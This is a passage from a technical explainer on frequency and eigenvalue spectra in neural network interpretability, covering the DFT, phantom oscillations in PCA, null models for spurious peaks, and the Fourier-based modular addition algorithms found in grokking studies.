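# Fourier, wavelet and spectral analysis of the inside of sequence models

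## What a frequency spectrum of a sequence model measures

Fourier, wavelet and eigenvalue methods break a set of numbers into simpler patterns, many of them repeating waves. Engineers use them on sound and images, and researchers now use them on the numbers inside neural networks, hoping that a regular wave will reveal what the network computes. Sometimes it does, but a wave can also come from the text the network was trained on, its designers' choices, or the method of analysis. Looking at the plot is not enough to tell these apart.

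A sequence model is a neural network that processes an ordered series of inputs. In a language model, the inputs are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or short numbers. Recurrent networks take in one token at a time and carry a state forward. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, process many positions together and pass information between them through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. Both designs have weights, which are adjusted during training and then stay fixed, and activations, which the network computes from a particular input, layer by layer and token by token. One block of weights, the embedding matrix, holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the computation for each token starts from its vector.

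In a transformer each token position also has a running vector, the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer ℓ updates it by addition:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a wave that one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. Much of the work on periodic structure is on either this stream or the embedding matrix.

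### From a list of numbers to a spectrum

Take N numbers x₀, x₁, …, x_(N−1) in a fixed order. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites them as a sum of N waves. Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, gives the standard formula:

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N−1

Each value of k, called a "bin", stands for a wave that completes k cycles over the N samples. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine of that frequency, so the formula multiplies the signal by the wave, sample by sample, and sums the products. The products add up to a large total when the signal rises and falls in step with the wave, and mostly cancel otherwise.

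The result Xₖ is a complex number. Its squared magnitude |Xₖ|² is the power at frequency k, and its angle is the phase, which gives where in its cycle the wave starts. The wave's period is N/k samples. A plot of power against k is the frequency spectrum, and a spike is a point that stands above its neighbours.

For example, let the signal be the eight samples 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. For k = 2, the exponential repeats the values 1, −i, −1, i. Its products with the signal are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which add up to 4, so the power in bin 2 is 16. For k = 1, the four nonzero products are 1, i, −1 and −i, which add up to zero. The sum is also zero in all the remaining bins except bin 6, where it is again 4. So the spectrum is zero except for spikes at bins 2 and 6.

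The power in bin 2 is expected, because the signal completes two cycles in eight samples, a period of four. Bin 6 is its mirror image, because a wave with six cycles in eight samples passes through the same points as a wave with two cycles running backwards. For any signal made of real numbers, bin N−k has the same power as bin k, which is why most published plots show only the lower half. Shifting the signal by one place, to 0, 1, 0, −1 and so on, changes X₂ from 4 to −4i. This is a change in phase only, so the power in bins 2 and 6 stays at 16.

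The mirror symmetry also limits the frequencies that samples can show. The fastest wave is 1, −1, 1, −1, which has a frequency of half a cycle per sample and a period of two samples. With one sample per token, a pattern with a period shorter than two tokens appears as a slower one.

### What the samples run over

Nothing in the formula says what n counts. The researcher chooses an axis, and the meaning of every period depends on that choice.

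Token position is the axis closest to ordinary time. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, recorded the activation of a single neuron in the language model BERT at each token of a text and treated the readings as a signal. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the DFT that needs only real numbers. Slow waves on this axis change over paragraphs and fast ones from word to word. Their table of frequency bands lists the fastest band as having periods of one to two tokens, but sampling once per token cannot capture periods shorter than two tokens. In their formula, the wave with index k takes 2N/k tokens per cycle, where N is the number of tokens in the text, so for a text of 512 tokens that band (indices 130 to 511) has periods of about two to eight tokens.

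Another axis is the integer that a token stands for. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the Llama-3 vocabulary. They put the embeddings in numerical order, Fourier-transformed each coordinate along that order, and added up the powers across coordinates. A spike at period 10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten integers, so the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 have a component in common. The analyst imposes this order, which doesn't have to appear in any text.

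The famous spectra from modular arithmetic, or addition that wraps around like hours on a clock, are taken over input values, not over time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input is only three tokens long (the two numbers and an equals sign), so there is hardly any sequence for a wave to run along. The transform is taken over the 113 possible values of an input number, and the network relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 has a period of 113/14, or about eight. This period is measured in integers, not tokens or steps of computation, and nothing in the network oscillates while it runs.

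A third choice is the offset between two positions. Many transformers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates by angles proportional to token position before the model compares two tokens. The comparison yields an attention score, and *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes it as a sum over the rotated pairs:

score = Σᵢ [aᵢ cos(θᵢΔ) + bᵢ sin(θᵢΔ)]

Here Δ is the offset, and aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the content of the two tokens. *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out that the design fixes the frequencies θᵢ, and content sets only the amplitudes and phases. A spike at one of the θᵢ is therefore expected, but measuring how strongly a trained model uses each frequency can reveal something new.

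In networks that track an animal's or a robot's location, the axis is space. The signal is a unit's activation at each point of a room, and the transform is two-dimensional. Researchers compare these units with grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced places. A few studies use other axes. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), for example, takes a wavelet transform, which measures frequency locally, across the layers of a model. A "period of 10" might therefore mean ten tokens, ten integers or ten layers, and two spikes at the same period may be unrelated.

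### The other spectrum

Mathematicians also use "spectrum" for the eigenvalues of a matrix, and papers on neural networks switch between the two senses with little warning. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector v that A only stretches or shrinks, so Av = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and the set of all eigenvalues is the eigenvalue spectrum. Unlike a frequency spectrum, it doesn't involve waves or require an ordered axis.

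The "activation spectra" in *Spectral Lens* (2026), for example, are eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a model's activations. They measure how widely the activations spread along different directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same eigenvalues. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the use of PCA on sequence models back to Elman's 1991 study of a recurrent network processing sentences. Randomly shuffling the activations for a text leaves the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues unchanged, but greatly changes the frequency spectrum over token position.

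*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses at once. It treats the tokens of a prompt as points in a network whose links are the attention weights. The eigenvectors of the network's graph Laplacian, a matrix built from these links, are patterns over the tokens, and their eigenvalues order them from those that vary smoothly across the links to those that change sharply. The paper measures how much of the model's activations falls on each pattern. "High frequency" here means a sharp difference between tokens with a strong attention link, which may be hundreds of positions apart. Another of the paper's measures, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a normalized version of the Laplacian, is computed from the attention links alone and measures how well they connect the tokens.

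If the links formed a ring, with each point connected equally to its two neighbours, these eigenvectors would be sines and cosines.

### Why sinusoids turn up on every cycle

Suppose someone counts how often the names of the four seasons appear near each other in text, and suppose the (invented) counts depend only on how far apart two seasons are: 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbours, 0 for opposites. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

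```
3  1  0  1
1  3  1  0
0  1  3  1
1  0  1  3
```

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a matrix is circulant. It is shift-invariant, because its entries depend only on the difference between two places on the cycle. Multiply it by (1, 0, −1, 0), half of the signal from the earlier example, and the result is (3, 0, −3, 0), three times the same vector. The other eigenvectors are just as easy to check:

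| Eigenvector | Cycles round the year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

All four are sampled waves. Plotting each season by its entries in the two middle rows puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle, although the table contained only counts.

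Different counts would have given the same waves, because the waves are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. Bamieh proves this using the shift S, which moves every entry one place round a cycle of n places. An eigenvector of S is a list in which each entry is a fixed multiple λ of its neighbour. After n steps the list is back where it began, so λⁿ = 1. The solutions are n equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane, and the lists they generate are sampled waves. For any circulant matrix C, shifting before applying C gives the same result as shifting afterwards, so SC = CS. If v is one of the waves, then S(Cv) = C(Sv) = λCv. The only vectors that S multiplies by λ are multiples of v, so Cv is a multiple of v, and v is an eigenvector of C too.

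The Fourier modes are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix C, whatever its entries. The entries affect only the eigenvalue spectrum, which is the DFT of the first column. For example, a first column of (3, 1, 0, 1) gives the eigenvalues 5, 3, 1, 3.

This explains why Fourier analysis finds some real algorithms. Adding b on a cycle of n numbers means shifting by b places, and a shift is a circulant matrix. In the Fourier basis, this shift becomes a set of separate rotations, each by a fixed angle. A network can therefore add modulo 113 by performing these rotations, as Nanda's network does.

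The same fact produces sinusoids even where no algorithm uses them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studies word embeddings, simple models that learn only from how often words appear together. These models in effect store the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of co-occurrence statistics. How often two months appear together depends mostly on the interval between them, so the matrix is nearly circulant over the months and their embeddings lie on a circle. The models have no layers that could perform addition on the months. PCA also computes eigenvectors, so it returns waves from any data whose covariance is shift-invariant on a cycle.

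### Four things a spectrum might support

Since the same wave can have such different origins, it helps to ask exactly what a given spectrum is evidence for. There are four claims someone might make, each stronger than the one before:

1. A periodic pattern is present.
2. The periodic quantity can be decoded from the activations or weights.
3. The model uses it.
4. The model runs a particular algorithm on it.

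A spike in the spectrum shows that a periodic component is present, but such a component can arise without a model. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, and also in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

A linear probe, a simple classifier, tests whether a quantity can be decoded from a model's vectors. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text, then used probes to predict each number's remainder after division by 10 from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer's embeddings scored 85. The LSTM's stayed at chance, even though their spectrum had a larger spike at period 10. The spike reflects how far apart the averages of the ten remainder groups are, but a probe also needs the embeddings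 within each group to be close together. Fu and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat chance without power at period 10 or its harmonics, and that no amount of power guarantees success.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. Accuracy alone therefore does not show which direction, if any, the model uses. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the model. Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence that their network uses its key frequencies, because removing them reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

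The algorithm is the hardest of the four to establish, because a model can represent values on a circle and still compute the answer some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converting 14 into February. The model also represents the months on a circle, so someone looking only at the spectrum of the month embeddings would have wrongly guessed that it goes halfway round the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14.

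Interventions can mislead here too. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, cites studies in which an explanation scored well on validation tests but failed to identify the mechanism. A mechanism found in one network also may not carry over to another. Earlier work on modular addition found that changing the training settings could lead to a qualitatively different mechanism, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

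## Oscillations produced by the analysis itself

Even the weakest of these claims, that a periodic pattern is present, can be false. PCA produces waves from data that only change smoothly. The Fourier transform can also mislead when records are short, samples are sparse or the data drift randomly.

### Phantom oscillations in PCA

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA can find oscillating components in data that don't oscillate. A commentary on the result, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), traces the effect to two ordinary properties of recordings: they vary smoothly over time or space, and the same event comes slightly earlier in some than in others.

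A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there are eight recordings, each eight time steps long. Each contains a single bump with heights 1, 2, 1 and is zero everywhere else. The bump comes one step later in each recording, and a bump that runs off the end continues at the start. PCA subtracts the average recording and then gives these components:

| Principal components | Shape | Share of variance |
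|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | sine and cosine, one cycle | 73% |
| 3 and 4 | sine and cosine, two cycles | 25% |
| 5 and 6 | sine and cosine, three cycles | 2% |

Nothing in the recordings repeats. The six waves are just a way of building a bump, since they add up where the bump is and cancel elsewhere. If we plot each recording by its scores on components 1 and 2, the eight points lie on a circle, which is easy to mistake for evidence of rotation.

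The waves appear because the covariance matrix is circulant, so the shape of the bump affects only how much of the variance each component explains. The blogger Konstantin (2012) made a jagged signal from 50 random levels, each held for five samples, and ran PCA on 1,000 randomly shifted copies of it. The leading components were again a sine and a cosine.

Smooth data give a similar result without any shifted copies. If the covariance between two points depends only on the distance z between them, sine waves are again eigenvectors, as *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) proves for images. Writing c(z) for that covariance, the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency ω, and hence its variance, is

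Σ_z c(z) cos(ωz)

In smooth data, c(z) is large for nearby points and falls off gradually. A slow cosine stays positive over those short distances and gives a large sum, while a fast one changes sign and mostly cancels. (Near the ends of a real recording some terms are missing, which distorts the waves a little.)

Phantom oscillations therefore have a recognizable signature. Each component oscillates at its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance, as Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, a study of networks trained on nuclear physics. On a closed cycle, as in the bump example, each frequency has two components, a sine and a cosine.

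### Random walks look like waves too

A random walk is enough to produce the signature. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studied a point that moves by a random step ξₜ at each time t, so xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another, and the calculation no longer depends on the details of the randomness.

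What remains is the inverse of a matrix with 2 on its diagonal and −1 on either side. For a long walk of n steps this matrix is nearly circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, and its eigenvalues are 2[1 − cos(πk/n)]. These are smallest for the slowest waves. PCA uses the inverse, so the slowest waves get the most variance:

projection onto component k ∝ cos(πkt/n)

share of variance = 6/(π²k²)

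The first component therefore makes half a cycle over the whole walk and accounts for 61% of the variance. The second makes one cycle and accounts for 15%, and the third makes one and a half and accounts for 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs give Lissajous curves, the looping figures produced by plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other.

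Researchers often make such plots to show how a network's weights move during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and the paths from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was extra variance on the first component, a sign that the weights were also moving steadily in one direction. So a parabola in a plot of training can be explained without reference to what the network learned.

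The same problem affects plots of a model's behaviour. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and ran PCA on their outputs at 2,203 points in training. Some of the resulting paths bent towards a general solution before turning towards one specialized to the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues note that a random process can produce turning points like these. They trusted theirs only because the error on unfamiliar tasks, which they measured separately, matched the paths by first falling and then rising.

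A transformer's residual stream is also a running sum, with one update per layer. If those updates were unrelated and of similar size, PCA across the layers would still produce a smooth curve with a bend.

Oscillations from a real mechanism can look different from those the analysis produces. In a network trained on modular addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found frequency 35 in components 1 and 2, frequency 8 in components 3 and 4, and frequency 25 in components 5 and 6. Smoothness would have put frequency 8, the lowest of the three, first. But plotting two components with different frequencies gives a Lissajous curve here too, so we can't tell from the curve alone where the waves came from.

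### Leakage and aliasing

The Fourier transform uses a fixed basis, whereas PCA derives one from the data, but it can still put power at the wrong frequencies, an effect called leakage. Each bin stands for a whole number of cycles per recording. If a wave completes exactly 10 cycles, all its power goes into bin 10 (and the mirror-image bin). If it completes 10.5 cycles, no bin matches it, so its power spreads across many bins. Bins 10 and 11 each get about 41% of the power, bins 9 and 12 about 4.5% each, and bins 8 and 13 about 1.6% each, with the rest spread more thinly.

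A Fourier transform can show oscillations that aren't in the recording because it in effect joins the recording's end to its beginning. If the two ends don't match, the join is a sudden jump, which takes waves of many frequencies to build. A steady trend creates such a jump. The samples 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 contain no oscillation, yet bins 1 to 4 of their transform have powers of about 109, 32, 19 and 16.

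Subtracting the trend first deals with the second case. The usual remedy for waves that don't fit is tapering, which means multiplying the recording by a curve that falls smoothly to zero at both ends. With the Hann window, a common choice, the share in bins 8 and 13 drops from 1.6% to 0.04%. But tapering also widens the spike, so a wave of exactly 10 cycles now keeps two-thirds of its power in bin 10 and loses a sixth to each neighbouring bin.

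Leakage matters less for some of the number spectra. The integers modulo 113 form a true cycle, so there is no mismatch where the last value meets the first. The numbers 0 to 999 do not form a cycle, but periods of 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000 evenly, so their spikes do not leak. The spike for a period of 7 would leak, because 7 does not divide 1,000 evenly.

Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart. Suppose an activation repeats every five tokens, but a researcher saves it only at every fourth token. Successive readings fall at stages 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the pattern, so it seems to run backwards with a period of five readings, or 20 tokens. Tapering doesn't help, because the saved readings are the same as those of a slower wave. The researcher has to save readings more often, or smooth away the fast variation before discarding any. Changing the spacing can also reveal aliasing. At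 every third token, the same pattern appears to have a period of 7.5 tokens, whereas a real 20-token wave would stay at 20.

Spectra over integers don't have this problem, because there is nothing between the samples to miss.

### Peaks in random noise

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

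The same mistake is easy to make with a frequency spectrum. If someone tests 500 frequencies at the usual 5% level, about 25 will pass even when the data are pure noise. The tallest spike will also look impressive, because in 500 bins of white noise, which has the same expected power at every frequency, the tallest is typically about seven times the average. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each frequency must pass at 0.01%.

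That isn't enough when the background spectrum slopes. Many natural signals drift, and their power rises towards low frequencies, which is known as red noise. Such signals can rise and fall a few times in a way that looks regular. Astronomers have had this problem with quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies. A search of 243,486 quasars turned up one, PG 1302–102, whose brightness seemed to vary with a period of 5.2 years, a possible sign of two black holes in orbit. The data covered only about two cycles, or ten years.

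Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, found that a simple random process explained a quasar's brightness better than a sine wave did, by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰. They also simulated 100,000 light curves from each of two kinds of red noise. One or two in every thousand passed as periodic, mostly with 1.5 to 2.5 cycles. At that rate, a search of this size would produce several hundred false candidates. The simulations also gave many good fits at periods of about a year or less, which Vaughan and colleagues had to exclude. These fits came from aliasing, because telescopes could observe the quasar only in certain months.

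*Detection of periodic signals in AGN red noise light curves* (2021) gives a rough rule that red noise can look nearly sinusoidal on timescales longer than a third of the recording. In a text of 512 tokens, any period above about 170 tokens is therefore doubtful.

### Choosing a null model

To find out what an analysis reports in the absence of an oscillation, we can run it on data that lack one but are otherwise similar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its name from the fish, recommends this for interpretability research in general and gives the standard formula for the result:

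p = (1 + number of null results at least as strong as the real one) / (B + 1)

B is the number of null data sets. With 20 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold for 500 frequencies would require at least 9,999. Comparing the tallest real peak with the tallest peak from each null data set, all measured relative to the expected background, takes less computation. This is a single test that already accounts for the number of frequencies.

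The hard part is deciding which properties of the signal the null data should keep. Shuffling a signal destroys its order and leaves a spectrum that is flat on average. Any smooth signal will have more low-frequency power than its shuffled copies, whether or not it repeats. A test for a spike against a sloping background therefore needs null data with the same slope. Allen and Smith, in *Monte Carlo SSA*, developed such a test for climate records, using simulated noise and a relative of PCA that works on delayed copies of a series.

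Another option is to keep the power at each frequency and choose the phases at random. These phase-randomised surrogates contain the same spikes as the real data, so they can't show whether a spike is real. They are more useful for checking PCA. If we randomise each unit's phases separately, the surrogates are as smooth as the real activations but have no events shared between units, and PCA will find sinusoids in them. Sinusoidal components in the real data are therefore evidence of more than smoothness only if they differ from the surrogates' components, for example in their order or their share of the variance.

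A neural network can also be compared with an untrained copy that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made this comparison for BERT, using linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomly initialized copies. In a second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because the token embeddings already contain much of it.

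An untrained network is a good control for spectra over token position. It processes the same text with the same position encoding, so training cannot be the source of a spike that appears in both networks. It is a poor control for phantom oscillations in spectra over integers, because its random embeddings make 7 no more similar to 8 than to 500, and PCA therefore has no smoothness to turn into waves. Training might simply make neighbouring numbers similar, and PCA would then find waves only in the trained network. The right control in that case is a set of embeddings that are smooth but not periodic. Randomly rotating the activations, another control the paper lists, would be useless here, because rotation changes neither PCA scores nor power summed over coordinates.

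### A helix in a nuclear physics network

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own learned embedding, as in modular addition, and the data covered 3,363 nuclei. When they plotted the embeddings on the first three principal components, the numbers lay in order along a helix. A helix combines a circle with steady movement along an axis, so it looks like a periodic code. They knew that PCA can produce waves by itself, and they gave two reasons to think that this did not explain the helix.

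One was that the components matter for the predictions. They kept the first few, set the rest to zero, and ran the remainder of the network. Relatively few components recovered most of the accuracy. This shows that the components are not meaningless, but it does little to explain why they are wavy. PCA picks the directions with the most variance, so keeping them preserves most of any smooth data set, and in the bump example six phantom waves reproduce every recording perfectly.

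Their other reason was that the embeddings had more structure than noise would give, including a split between even and odd numbers. This is much stronger evidence, at least for the split. Alternating between even and odd is the fastest wave possible on the integers, so smoothness would give it the least variance, yet it appears in the third component of the proton embeddings. The split also has a physical explanation, since protons and neutrons tend to pair up. Networks with a clearer split made better predictions on unseen nuclei.

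The helix is harder to judge. It appeared only in networks trained to predict binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Networks trained on other properties often had their numbers partly in order but had no helix. Those networks serve as a null model, though an imperfect one if their embeddings were less smooth. Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the embeddings. Stretching it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the curves, so the network uses the shape.

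But a network can use a wave that reflects no periodicity in nature. Kitouni and colleagues explain the helix by noting that, for each number of neutrons, the binding energy per particle peaks at a certain number of protons and falls on both sides. The peak moves as the number of neutrons grows. This resembles the example of a bump that occurs at varying times, and a network that compresses a table of these energies might learn sinusoids for the same reason that PCA returns them. Kitouni and colleagues also found a similar helix after training on energies from a standard formula, whose only periodic term is the one for even and odd numbers. Running PCA directly on the table of binding energies would show whether the waves appear without a network.

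## Modular addition: networks that compute with sines and cosines

Modular addition is an easier case to judge than nuclear physics because the task itself is periodic. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, a network must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Researchers usually choose a prime p, such as 59 or 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes just before 8.

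Nanda and colleagues trained their single-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. It soon got all the training pairs right while failing on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The network couldn't have memorized answers for pairs it had never seen, and Nanda and colleagues examined its weights to find out how it was computing those answers.

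### Adding numbers by adding angles

The algorithm places the numbers on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Counting from 0 up to p goes round the circle k times and ends at the starting point. The network then adds two numbers by adding their angles:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies.
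2. The attention and MLP layers combine products of these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, w(a + b).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights turn these two values into a score, cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up the scores from its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Step 2 uses the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

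sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Step 3 uses another identity of the same kind:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer c, so the network can store them as weights. The score is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p, so the network needs no extra step to reduce the sum modulo p.

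Step 2 is the difficult one for a neural network, because the identities need products and most of the network's parts compute weighted sums. Attention can compute products because it multiplies vectors by attention weights, and both depend on the input.

Take 3 + 6 with p = 7 and k = 1. The number 3 sits at the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 at (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where the number 2 sits, and 9 does leave a remainder of 2. The scores for all seven answers, at each of the three frequencies that exist for p = 7, are:

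| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

### Why one frequency is not enough

In the example, a single frequency already picks the right answer, by a margin of 0.38. Using all three widens the margin to 3.5. The difference matters much more on a circle with 113 points, where the nearest rival is only 1/113 of a turn away. Its score is cos(2π/113), so the right answer leads by

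1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015

The choice of frequency doesn't change this number. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the same 113 points on the circle in a different order. The network could in principle magnify the small lead by multiplying its scores by a thousand or more, but that takes large weights, and training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks them.

Using several frequencies solves the problem because the highest-scoring wrong answers are different at each frequency. At frequency 14, they are the numbers 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. At frequency 35, those same numbers score −0.99, nearly the lowest score possible, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 42 away. If we add up the five frequencies in Nanda's network with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 away, score 2.59, so the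 lead grows from 0.0015 with a single frequency to about 2.4.

### Testing the algorithm against the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the embeddings, where only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable power. The network relies on five of these, and its later parts hardly use the sixth. Phantom oscillations would have appeared mainly at the lowest frequencies, so they don't explain this spectrum.

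They then compared the rest of the network with the formulas:

| Part of the network | What the algorithm predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Map from MLP neurons to output scores | A cosine and a sine in c at each of five frequencies | The remainder has under 0.55% of the map's size |
| MLP activations along the ten directions this map uses | cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 93% to 98% of variance |
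| Output scores | A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) | 95% of variance |

In the third row, the formula fits over 1.4 million output scores, one for each combination of a, b and c, with just five adjustable numbers.

Most individual neurons followed the pattern too. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with the expressions raised the network's loss by only 3%.

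The interventions are stronger evidence than these fits. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the MLP activity along the ten directions, the loss halved. The rest of the activity was evidently increasing the loss overall, perhaps because some of it was left over from memorization. When they instead removed the activity along the ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

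The same method also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output scores at each stage of training. Early on, this made no difference to the network's performance on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, it hurt that performance more and more, even though accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. So the Fourier algorithm formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. That jump came as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

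Most of this evidence comes from one network, although Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in others. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) tested the frequencies in 20 transformers, trained with p = 113 in two "languages" that had separate tokens for the numbers but shared the layers in between. For each network, they recorded the MLP activations for every pair (a, b), applied a Fourier transform over a and b, and found the five strongest frequencies among the patterns that depend on a + b.

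When they then kept only the average activation and these five frequencies, accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing only the five frequencies cut it by 99 percentage points, to about the level of guessing. Some of their other networks also had to learn a second task. In the hardest case, which combined addition with finding the larger of the two numbers, the five frequencies alone still gave an average accuracy of 94% on addition.

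Removing parts of a network can do damage whichever parts they are, so a test like this benefits from a control. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, included one. They used networks without attention and p = 31, which allows 15 frequencies, and filtered the weights that read the input numbers:

| Six frequencies | Accuracy if kept | Accuracy if removed |
|---|---|---|
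| Strongest | 86% | 19% |
| Chosen at random | 40% | 62% |

The difference between the rows shows that the strongest frequencies matter most. A drop alone would have been weak evidence, because removing six random frequencies reduced the network's accuracy by more than a third.

### Clock and Pizza

A network can depend on these frequencies without using the angle-addition identities. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention that gave every position the same weight. Both reached full accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but only the network with ordinary attention behaved as the identities predict. Zhong and colleagues called its method the Clock and the other network's method the Pizza.

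The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and their sum is 4. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Every pair whose sum is 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

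In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The bracket gives half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front can be negative, which puts the point on the opposite side of the centre. To get the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore the side. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary MLP neurons can compute absolute values easily. No step multiplies a function of a by a function of b. The two algorithms end up with slightly different scores:

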